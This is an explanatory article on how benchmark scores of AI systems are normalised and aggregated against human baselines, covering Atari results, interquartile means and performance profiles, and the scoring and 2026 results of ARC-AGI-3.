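| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 79,716 | 1.15 | 0.22 |
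| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | 1.01 | −1.01 |

Badia and colleagues used a capped human-normalised score to reward programs for being good at every game. It counts any result above 1 as 1 and any result below 0 as 0, then averages the results. The next table compares this score with the usual summaries. Agent57 was built on NGU and R2D2.

| Summary over 57 games | Agent57 | R2D2 (improved version) | NGU | MuZero |
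|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47.7 | 54.6 | 34.2 | 56.6 |
| Median | 19.3 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 23.8 |
| Games above the tester | 57 | 54 | 51 | 51 |
| Capped mean | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5th percentile | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.0003 |

MuZero ranks first by the mean and the median but last by the capped mean. It scored below human level on six games, and its capped scores on those games add up to only 0.25, so its capped mean is 51.25/57, or 0.90. NGU also scored below human level on six games, but by less, so its capped mean is higher.

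The mean is a poor summary because one game can dominate it. In James Bond the tester scored just 274 points more than random play, so any program that learns to survive for a long time gets a very large multiple. Two later programs, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, each scored more than 50 times human level on this game in a comparison over 55 games. A score of 50 adds 50/55, or 0.91, to the mean, almost as much as matching the tester on all 54 other games. James Bond contributes 8.7 of Agent57's mean of 47.7.

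The median has the opposite fault. With 57 games, it is the 29th-highest score, which for MuZero is 23.8, on Seaquest. If MuZero had scored zero on all 28 games with lower scores, its median would still be 23.8.

MuZero has no usable geometric mean because it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and below random play on Skiing and Solaris. Agent57's scores are all positive, and the geometric mean of its per-game results is 16.3.

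A capped mean doesn't show how far a program is ahead of the tester, since any program that beats the tester on every game gets 1.00. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that Agent57 could still do much better on average, as MuZero did. The cap matters little for Skiing, where the best possible score is only 1.08 times human level.

The claim that Agent57 beat the human tester on all 57 games also rests on some narrow margins. On Skiing, Agent57 scored −4,203 ± 608 over six training runs, against −4,337 for the tester. If the ± figure is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the average is about 248 points, which is larger than the 134-point lead. On Private Eye, the lead is about 10,000 points and the standard error about 12,000. Badia and colleagues also reported the highest average reached at any point in training, which favours the program when scores fluctuate.

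A program's score relative to human level also depends on how long it has trained. Agent57 passed the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives results for Agent57 on Alien that work out to 0.42 times human level after 1 billion frames and 37 times after 90 billion. The paper's own program, which learns faster, reached 5.9 times human level after 200 million. A claim that a program is above or below human level on Alien should therefore include the number of training frames.

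### World records instead of a tester

Researchers describe the tester's scores differently. Kumaran and Hassabis attribute them to a professional, and the Agent57 paper lists them under "Average Human". Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call them a beginner baseline. They found registered world records for 58 of the 61 games they studied and converted these to the usual scale. The median record was 44 times the tester's level, and the mean was 993 times.

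They then used the records as the human baseline. Rainbow, a program that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 2 times human level and a mean of about 8 when compared with the tester. When compared with the records, the same scores gave a median of 0.042 and a mean of 0.24, and Rainbow beat the record on two games.

Part of the gap could have come from playing time. Players set many records over several hours, while researchers usually stopped a program's game after 30 minutes, and sometimes after five. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues tested this by retraining Rainbow under stricter rules and changing only the time limit.

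| Time limit per game | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.024 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.026 | 0.17 | 1 |
| none | 0.028 | 0.25 | 3 |

Removing the time limit helped on a few games, but the median hardly moved, so lack of time doesn't explain most of the gap. Without a limit, a score in an endless game can grow indefinitely, so the mean counts scores in such games only up to twice the record. Games were also stopped after five minutes without a reward, because a bug in the emulator (the software that imitates the console) could leave a program stuck for more than 20 hours.

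The stricter rules mattered more than the time limit. One rule repeats some of the program's actions at random, which stops it from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. Under the stricter rules, Rainbow's median at 30 minutes fell from 0.042 to 0.026, a drop nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both were trained the same way.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) extended the world-record baseline to all 57 games and disputed the claim that Agent57 was superhuman. Both positions are defensible, since the tester's scores and the world records represent different levels of human play. A record is still a poor denominator for a program limited to 30 minutes of play.

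### A hundred runs per program

Chance affects several parts of training a reinforcement learning program, including its starting parameters and the moves it explores. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, the new program scored 87,793 ± 104,612 on Bank Heist after 1 billion frames, a spread larger than the average. Repeating the training would show how far a score can be trusted, but five runs on each of 50 games can take more than 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics card, so most papers report three to ten runs per game.

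Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how reliable median scores are when they are based on only a few runs. They used Atari 100k, a smaller version of the test with 26 games and only two to three hours of play per game, which let them train each of five published programs 100 times on every game. To simulate studies with fewer runs, they repeatedly drew three, five or ten of the 100 at random and calculated the median score each time.

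The medians varied so much that the published ranking of some programs was in doubt. OTR, for example, had a higher published median than DER, but judging by the larger sample, DER might be better. Agarwal and colleagues found that a stable median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assume are enough.

In another test they compared one of the programs, SPR, with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting an improvement of 25 per cent in the median took 25 runs, and detecting one of 10 per cent took 100. Even when the two were identical, their medians could differ by 20 per cent after 100 runs each.

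Unlike a plain mean, the median is also biased, meaning that it is wrong on average as well as variable. Suppose a program always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.6 on another, and on a third scores either 0 or 1 with equal chance. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, with a median of 0.5. A team that runs it once gets a median of 0.2 if the third score is 0 and 0.6 if it is 1, which is 0.4 on average. If the steady scores were 0.4 and 0.9 instead, the average would be 0.65, though the true median would still be 0.5. More runs shrink the error, but its size and direction depend on the program, so it doesn't cancel when two programs are compared. SPR's median shifted by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival.

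Some published gains came from how researchers chose which score to report. The reported score for a program called CURL was the best of ten evaluations during training. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, the program CURL was supposed to improve on, and DER scored far higher than CURL.

### Intervals from resampling

Since few teams can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing a range for the summary score, calculated by a method called the stratified bootstrap. With 10 runs on each of 26 games, it works as follows:

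1. For each game, draw 10 scores at random from its 10 runs, allowing the same run to be drawn more than once.
2. Calculate the summary statistic from the resulting 260 scores.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 50,000).
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

"Stratified" means the draws are made separately for each game, so every game keeps its weight. Pooling the games also helps make up for having few runs per game. With about 10 runs per game, these ranges contained the true value roughly as often as they should, but with three runs they were too narrow. A range for a single game needed 20 to 30 runs.

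The range covers only random variation between training runs, because the list of games stays fixed. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games along with the runs, to estimate how a program would do on a different but similar list, and the ranges became much wider. The wider range is the relevant one for judging how good a program is at video games in general.

### The interquartile mean and the optimality gap

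Agarwal and colleagues proposed two statistics to replace the plain mean and the median. One is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores from all runs on all games. Like the median, it ignores extreme scores, but it uses half of the data instead of one or two games, so it is much steadier. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, while the expected interquartile mean differed by only 0.006.

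The optimality gap is the average shortfall from human level, so lower is better. A result of 0.3 has a shortfall of 0.7, and any result of 1 or more has none. If no result is below random play, the optimality gap equals 1 minus the capped mean of Badia and colleagues. The analyst can set a target other than human level.

The eight multiples from the comparison of means are 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 1.25, 2, 4 and 100. Their median is halfway between 0.8 and 1.25, or 1.03. Their interquartile mean is (0.5 + 0.8 + 1.25 + 2)/4 = 1.14. The shortfalls on the four tasks below human level are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2, so the optimality gap is 2.35/8 = 0.29. The table shows how each statistic responds when some of the results change.

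| Change to the eight multiples | Arithmetic mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.6 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.29 |
| best task rises from 100 to 1,000 | 126.1 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.29 |
| worst two tasks fall to zero | 13.6 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| worst three tasks fall to zero | 13.5 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.40 |

Only the optimality gap clearly shows the failure on the two worst tasks, but like the capped mean, it leaves out any performance above human level.

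The interquartile mean is still an arithmetic mean of ratios, so it can give contradictory results when the two sides swap roles. The middle four multiples are 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 and 2, and their reciprocals are the same four numbers, so each side comes out 1.14 times as good as the other. Averaging the logarithms of the middle four and converting back gives exactly 1 in both directions.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one program beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 other games, one program had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating a rival it had supposedly improved on. This measure does not reflect the size of the difference. A performance profile gives a fuller picture by plotting the share of results above each threshold.

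### What dropping the worst quarter hides

Dropping the worst quarter of results is reasonable if they are mostly bad luck, but risky if they come from tasks on which the system reliably fails. In the published Atari results, which cover 57 games, the interquartile mean leaves out each program's lowest 14 and highest 14 games. Calculated from the average score on each game, it is 29.7 for MuZero and 21.4 for Agent57. MuZero's lowest 14 include all six games on which it lost to the human tester, so it comes out well ahead despite having the worse failures.

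The interquartile mean also drops different games for each program. On Asteroids, MuZero scored 145 times human level and Agent57 scored 3.2 times. This is one of the largest differences between them, but the game counts toward neither mean because it is in MuZero's top quarter and Agent57's bottom quarter. Two interquartile means can therefore summarize different sets of tasks, which makes the statistic harder to interpret when individual tasks matter.

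As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the average of the worst quarter of scores. On the Atari game averages, this is 2.2 for Agent57 and 0.8 for MuZero, although MuZero has the higher interquartile mean. They found a similar pattern in their own comparison of programs trained for 200 million frames, where newer programs had usually gained on humans on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level. In the eight-task example, the worst quarter averages 0.18 and the interquartile mean is 1.14, so someone planning to use the system for all eight tasks would want both numbers.

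### Aggregation in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have adopted some of these recommendations and ignored others. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses fixed random and human scores from the 2015 DQN results for the 26 games of Atari 100k. It reports average score differences on the human-normalised scale. Reusing the old values keeps results comparable across a decade of papers, but it also carries forward any mistakes in the tester's scores.

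*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* studies simulated robots rather than video games, but repeated runs raise the same problem there. Its table for seven walking and running tasks reports the highest score from each run, averaged over the runs. This is close to the practice that Agarwal and colleagues criticized in CURL, and it favours programs whose scores fluctuate. Some of the paper's supporting experiments use two runs per setting.

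Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained single programs on many tasks at once, including the 26 Atari games. They follow Agarwal and colleagues in giving bootstrap intervals over runs, but summarize the tasks with a plain mean. The mean is harmless for most of their benchmarks. Scores in one set of robot tasks can't exceed 1,000, and those in another are success rates, so no single task can dominate after scaling.

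Atari has no such limit. Nauman and colleagues also describe dividing the Atari scores by the human scores, without mentioning a floor. With the 2015 values, random button presses would then score 0.60 on Krull (1,598 points against the tester's 2,666) and −1.42 on Pong. Subtracting the random score first puts both at 0.

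## ARC-AGI-3: a capped score based on human efficiency

DeepMind's capped Atari score counts every result above the human tester's as 1. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, also caps its score. However, it measures how few moves a player needs instead of how many points the player earns, and it squares the result.

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are reserved for a competition. The private games are harder than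 the public ones.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation, which has five steps:

1. Count the AI system's actions, a, on each level it completes. Only moves that affect the game count, so reasoning and the use of tools are free.
2. Find the human baseline, h, which is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. With an even number of players, h is the higher of the two middle counts.
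3. Score the level as (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.
4. Average the levels of a game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.
5. Average the games.

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 20, the level score is 25 per cent. If the system needs 100, the score is 1 per cent. In a game with five levels the weights add up to 15, so a system that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 per cent.

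The score reflects efficiency as well as completion. A system that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions gets 25 per cent, while one that finishes only three levels at human pace gets 40 per cent. The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50 per cent was too much credit for using twice as many actions, and they wanted to penalize systems that try moves at random until something works. They scored levels separately because long levels would otherwise dominate the score. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than 5, so playing level 6 just 10 per cent less efficiently would add as many actions as all of level 1 takes.

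To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The published example of a model using ten times the human actions therefore can't occur on the official leaderboard, where the lowest score for a completed level is 4 per cent. The technical report calls the effect of this limit negligible, which is true for the level itself, but a stopped model also loses the chance to do better on later levels.

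The technical report prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. However, its text gives the maximum as 115 per cent, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing these games, gives the official scorer's formula as min(1.15, (h/a)²). With that formula, a system reaches the cap by using about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline.

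### Squaring and capping on a log scale

Fewer actions are better, so the multiple of human level on a game level is r = h/a. The logarithm of (h/a)² is 2 × log(h/a), so squaring doubles the log multiple. The table assumes a human baseline of 20 actions.

| AI system's actions | r | Log multiple | Level score | Log of level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | −0.70 | 0.04 | −1.40 |
| 40 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
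| 25 | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.64 | −0.19 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | +0.30 | 1.15 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 10 | +1 | 1.15 | +0.06 |

Squaring doubles the logarithm of the multiple, so for results below human level, halving the logarithm of the score recovers the log multiple. The cap removes information about how far a result exceeds human level. The last row is the technical report's example of an AI system that finds a shortcut. Without a cap, its level score would be 100, which would dominate the score for the whole game.

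Readers also can't work out a system's efficiency from its game score. In a five-level game, a system could score 25 per cent by finishing every level with twice as many actions as people, or by finishing only the first three levels with 26 per cent more actions than people.

### The human study

To get the baselines, ARC Prize paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. ARC Prize reported 458 participants on April 14, 2026, but the technical report, dated six days later, gives 486. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it independently.

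ARC Prize released data on 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145 (42 per cent) ended with the game solved. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only 2 of the 14 who played bp35 did. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games is therefore true of the players as a group but not of a typical player, as it was for ARC-AGI-2.

The released data also limit how high the average tester's score could be. Five of the public games had exactly ten players each. In one of these, ar25, five people finished all eight levels and the others stopped after 7, 6, 6, 5 and 0. Because a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, the ten averaged at most 74 per cent. The same calculation for all five games gives an average of at most 67 per cent, before any deduction for inefficient play. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 estimated 40 to 80 per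 cent from the technical report's graphs. In the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wrote that humans reliably score above 90 per cent, which these data don't support.

### The revision of April 2026

The first version of the score was stricter. It used the second-best of ten players as the baseline and capped each level score at 1, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the launch. Critics objected that this compared AI systems with a very good player. One gave the example of a median person who completes 60 per cent of the levels and needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. That person would score roughly 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or 27 per cent.

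On April 14, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap to 1.15. It gave two reasons. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one very efficient run penalized other players for bad luck. The old cap also kept a player who fell short of the baseline on one level below 100 per cent, however well they did on the others. Under the new cap, a player who reaches 1.15 on the first four of five levels can use almost 20 per cent more actions than the baseline on the last one and still get 100 per cent.

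ARC Prize puts the net effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The effect may be this small partly because the median and the second-best player are the same person when only two or three people complete a level. In five of the 25 public games, at most three people completed the final level, which has the largest weight.

ARC Prize also released new versions of 15 games with the revision. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on improving AI agents, warns that comparing scores from before and after the revision mixes up changes in the agents, the games and the scoring. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25. In the technical report of April 20, Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 0.50, ahead of Gemini with 0.40 and GPT-5.4 with 0.20. The new rules, the new games or repeated runs could have changed the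 order.

momom2, writing about the new rules, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had picked a measure to produce it. The two figures do measure different things, since the first records whether anybody finished and the second how efficiently a system played. But the contrast doesn't depend on the squaring. With the limit of five times the baseline, a model that completed every level would score at least 4 per cent. A score of 0.50 per cent therefore means that the model completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. Without the square, it would have scored at most 2.5 per cent.

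### Results from March to December 2026

The scores rose from under 1 to over 80 per cent in about nine months. The standard harness in the table is the software that ARC Prize uses to connect every model to the games. The last column gives results with settings that the model's provider supplies.

| Reported in | System | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
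| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Ratios between these scores overstate the improvement in play. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, and a few months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, about 18 times as much. Alberto described the newer model as 20 times better. If both models had completed the same levels, the newer one would have been only about 4.3 times as efficient, the square root of the ratio between their scores. But much of the gain probably came from completing more levels.

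How much a model retains between moves greatly affects its score. In July, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reran the model with two settings from its API, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarized old material instead of cutting it off, and the model scored 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable if the provider reported them along with the cost, but software built for the benchmark was not.

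The technical report uses an example to explain why it excludes such software. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, tr87, but the model still scored 0 on bp35.

By September the standard harness let a model carry forward notes of its choosing. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with this harness and with OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. On the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, while the cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, every setting from medium upwards scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, and the highest score cost about $19,000.

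Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6 per cent instead of 99.9, and that two Stanford researchers saw such shifting figures as a sign of repeated runs in search of the best score. ARC Prize's results include both figures, 98.6 at maximum effort and 99.9 at high effort. OpenAI's headline figure was therefore the best result from several settings, although the choice of setting hardly matters at scores this high.

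The adapter result seems better for comparing models with people, because human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The match isn't exact, since the testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The standard harness is better for comparing providers, and the models rank differently on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the results for the year, which ARC Prize announced on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent, but on the standard harness it was 11 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

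The same announcement covered the competition, in which teams submit open-source systems that run without internet access. Tufa Labs came first with 72.56 per cent, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. The second-placed team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that 4,923 teams took part and that 1.40 points separated first and second place. The competition systems played the fully private games, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

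Some of the progress may be specific to this kind of game. AI developers had known the format since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Witness, a separate, private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove that it happened.

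### Performance above the cap

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels, and Live Science reports that it used 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. These figures presumably describe the runs with the adapter, because a system that beat the median on 96 per cent of all levels would score far above 62.7 per cent.

An average saving of 51.7 per cent corresponds to a harmonic mean multiple of 1/(1 − 0.517) = 2.07. The geometric mean is at least as high, so the average base-10 log multiple is at least +0.32. A level on which the system is 2.07 times as efficient as people would score 4.3 without the cap, which lowers it to 1.15. The limit on the game score then reduces the total to 100 per cent.

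A later model that needed a quarter of the human actions would have a log multiple of +0.60 and would still score 100 per cent. The rise from 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gives almost no information about whether the newer model plays more efficiently. To distinguish runs with equal scores, *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions, although long levels have the most influence on that total. *Witness* (2026), the paper on the private puzzle games, uses ARC Prize's formula and also reports scores without the cap.

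A level that a system doesn't complete has no log multiple, like a failed run in *Singularity-Bench*. An average over completed levels therefore needs to be reported with the share of levels completed. For example, a system that finishes only the first level of each game, with half as many actions as humans, averages +0.30. A system that finishes every level with the same number of actions as humans averages 0, although it is clearly better.

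The log multiple also has a maximum on this benchmark, because each level has a shortest possible solution. If that solution takes a third of the baseline number of actions, no system can exceed +0.48 on the level, and two systems that find it will again get the same result.

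## The share of benchmarks above human level, year by year

The share above human level is the fraction of tasks in a stated list on which the multiple of human level, r, is greater than 1. For example, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Analysts often calculate the same share with whole benchmarks in place of tasks and track it from year to year. It is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on which benchmarks are on the list.

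### Counting benchmarks

Reproducing the count requires the list of benchmarks, the date, the human baseline for each benchmark and a rule for which AI systems are eligible. The rule can take the best result so far on each benchmark, whichever system achieved it, or use one named system throughout. If system P is above human level on five of ten benchmarks and system Q on the other five, the best-so-far share is 100 per cent, but each system's share is 50 per cent. When Declerck and colleagues found AI ahead of people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests, they took the best of five systems on each test, so no single system had to be ahead on all six.

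If the list of benchmarks and the human baselines stay fixed, the best-so-far share, which counts the best result to date on each benchmark, can never fall. A new system's own share can still be lower than that of the system it replaces. Someone choosing a system to buy needs the share for that system, because the best-so-far share may combine results from several products.

A single result can change the share of benchmarks above human level by at most 1/n, where n is the number of benchmarks. Of the eight hypothetical multiples used to compare averages (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 1.25, 2, 4 and 100), four exceed 1, so the share is 50 per cent. If the highest rises from 100 to 1,000, the share stays at 50 per cent, although the arithmetic mean rises more than ninefold.

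The share also doesn't depend on how the analyst calculates r. An AI system that scores 99 per cent where people score 90 is above human level whether the analyst compares successes, errors or odds. A score of zero counts as below human level, so it needs no special rule. Swapping the roles of AI and people causes no contradiction either, because people are ahead on all the remaining benchmarks if none is exactly at parity.

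The drawback is that a multiple of 1.01 counts the same as one of 100, and 0.99 the same as 0.001. Suppose ten benchmarks always have the same multiple as one another.

| Year | r on every benchmark | Improvement over the previous year | Share above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 times | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9.5 times | 0% |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.1 times | 100% |

The two large improvements leave the share at zero, and the small one takes it to 100 per cent. Scores on real benchmarks don't all rise together, so the actual curve is smoother, but its slope in any year still depends on how many benchmarks are close to human level.

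### Performance profiles

An analyst can recover some of the lost information by repeating the count at other thresholds. A performance profile is the curve that results. For every threshold τ, it gives the share of tasks on which r exceeds τ:

F(τ) = (number of tasks with r > τ) / n

For the eight multiples, some points on the curve are:

| Threshold τ | Tasks above it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8, 1.25, 2, 4, 100 | 5/8 |
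| 1 | 1.25, 2, 4, 100 | 4/8 |
| 2 | 4, 100 | 2/8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1/8 |

The task with a multiple of exactly 2 doesn't count as above 2. Counting multiples that are at least the threshold, instead of above it, gives 6/8 at a threshold of 0.5 and 3/8 at a threshold of 2, so analysts have to state which convention they use.

The curve's height at 1 is the share of benchmarks above human level, and the median is the multiple of human level at which the curve passes one half. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the area under the curve equals the arithmetic mean when no result is negative. The optimality gap is the area above the curve between 0 and 1, which is 0.29 here.

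If the horizontal axis shows base-10 log multiples, the average log multiple is the area under the curve to the right of parity (3/8) minus the area above the curve to the left of parity (2/8). The difference is 0.125, so the geometric mean of the multiples is 10^0.125 = 1.33.

Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, introduced the method to compare programs that solve optimization problems. They had no human baseline, so they divided each program's running time by that of the fastest program on the same problem. For each program, they then plotted the share of problems on which this ratio was at most τ. Their curves rise as τ increases, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' curves fall. The height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which a program was the fastest.

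In their test of four programs, LOQO was the fastest on about 61 per cent of problems. SNOPT was fastest less often, but it solved over 90 per cent of the problems when allowed more than 40 times the best time. A count of wins would favour LOQO, but a user who mainly needs every problem solved would prefer SNOPT.

The method also deals with failures. Dolan and Moré noted that an average running time can't include a problem that a program failed to solve. Dropping the problem is unfair to the programs that solved it, and adding a penalty means making up a number. In a profile, the failed problem stays in the denominator and never counts as solved. Likewise, a human multiple of zero is below every positive threshold, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a floor value.

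Agarwal and colleagues build their profiles from individual runs. If a program beats the human baseline in three of ten runs on a game, that game contributes 0.3 to the share at human level instead of 0 or 1. With M tasks and N runs of each, a single run can move the profile by at most 1/(MN). On Atari, the profiles of two programs often cross, so their order depends on the threshold. IQN, for example, seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above but worse below 2.

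Profiles lose one advantage of the simple share, because the formula for r affects the result at any threshold other than τ = 1. The system that scores 99 per cent against a human 90 is above a threshold of 2 if r compares error rates (a ratio of 10), but not if it compares success rates (a ratio of 1.1).

To show progress over time, an analyst can draw one line per threshold. In the example of the ten benchmarks that move together, the share above 0.05 rises from 0 to 100 per cent in year 2, two years before the share above 1 does. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still counts performance profiles among the most widely adopted tools for comparing optimization software, but published charts of AI against human performance usually have one line per benchmark.

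### Counting an uncertain result as a probability

A narrow lead over an uncertain human baseline can count as a probability instead of a full point. If the error in ln r is roughly bell-shaped with standard error s, the probability that the system is really above human level is

p = Φ(ln r / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution found in any statistics table or spreadsheet. This assumes that nothing else is known about the task. The sum of the probabilities divided by n is the expected share.

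Suppose the human figure has a standard error of 20 per cent and the AI score one of 10 per cent. Then s = 0.224, and five benchmarks might look like this:

| Measured r | Number of benchmarks | Simple count, each | Probability, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The simple count is four out of five, or 80 per cent. The probabilities add up to 2.87, so the expected share is 57 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four apparent leads are real is 26 per cent.

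The same approach works when it is unclear which human score is right. The average tester on ARC-AGI-2 probably solves between half and two-thirds of the tasks. If every value from 50 to 67 per cent is equally likely, Grok 4.7's score of 61.4 per cent counts as 0.67, and GPT-6.2's score of 95.8 per cent counts as 1. The uncertainty makes no difference when a model is far from human level. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives the human score on ClockBench as both 90.1 and 90.7 per cent, but the best model reads about half of the clocks correctly, so it counts as 0 either way.

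If one cause, such as badly paid participants, affects every baseline, the errors aren't independent. The expected share is still a fair summary, but the actual share could be much further from it than if the errors were independent. Publishing the share under both lenient and strict baselines shows how much it depends on them.

### Four charts of AI against human performance

Readers are most likely to see the share of benchmarks above human level presented as a chart of lines rising towards a human baseline. Of the four well-known charts of this kind, three have a common origin and the fourth appears in Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index.

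| Chart | Benchmarks | Scale | Lines above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench, 2021 | 6 | first result −1, human 0 | 6 by 2021 |
| Contextual AI, 2023 | 12 | first result −1, human 0 | at least 7 by 2023 |
| Our World in Data, updated April 2024 | the same 12 | first result −100, human 0 | at least 7 by 2023 |
| AI Index, 2026 edition | 11 | percentage of human baseline | 6 to 9 by the end of 2025 |

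The first chart is from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a website where people write test questions to trick AI models. The chart has six lines, for MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing telephone conversations), ImageNet, two versions of the reading test SQuAD, and GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. It illustrates that AI systems once took decades to pass people on a benchmark, but by 2021 often took a few years. ZME Science's *AI can now outperform humans in 5 key cognitive ways* later presented the data as five domains, with AI ahead of people in all of them.

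Kiela and colleagues were more cautious, writing that models with superhuman scores on such tests still failed on simple examples. Models that scored more than 90 per cent on two older tests of whether one sentence follows from another could not exceed 50 per cent on later rounds of ANLI, a version of the task with examples people wrote to fool AI models. ANLI would have added a seventh line to the chart, well below zero.

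In 2023, the company Contextual AI called the chart "hopelessly outdated" and published a new one with six further tests:

- SuperGLUE
- HellaSwag, on how an everyday scene continues
- MMLU, exam questions from many subjects
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- BIG-Bench Hard, tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people

Models had passed the human score on all six older tests and on SuperGLUE. Contextual AI described HellaSwag as basically solved and BIG-Bench Hard as the only test on which models still clearly lagged. A test can be basically solved without models scoring above human level, so an exact count of the benchmarks above that level requires the underlying scores.

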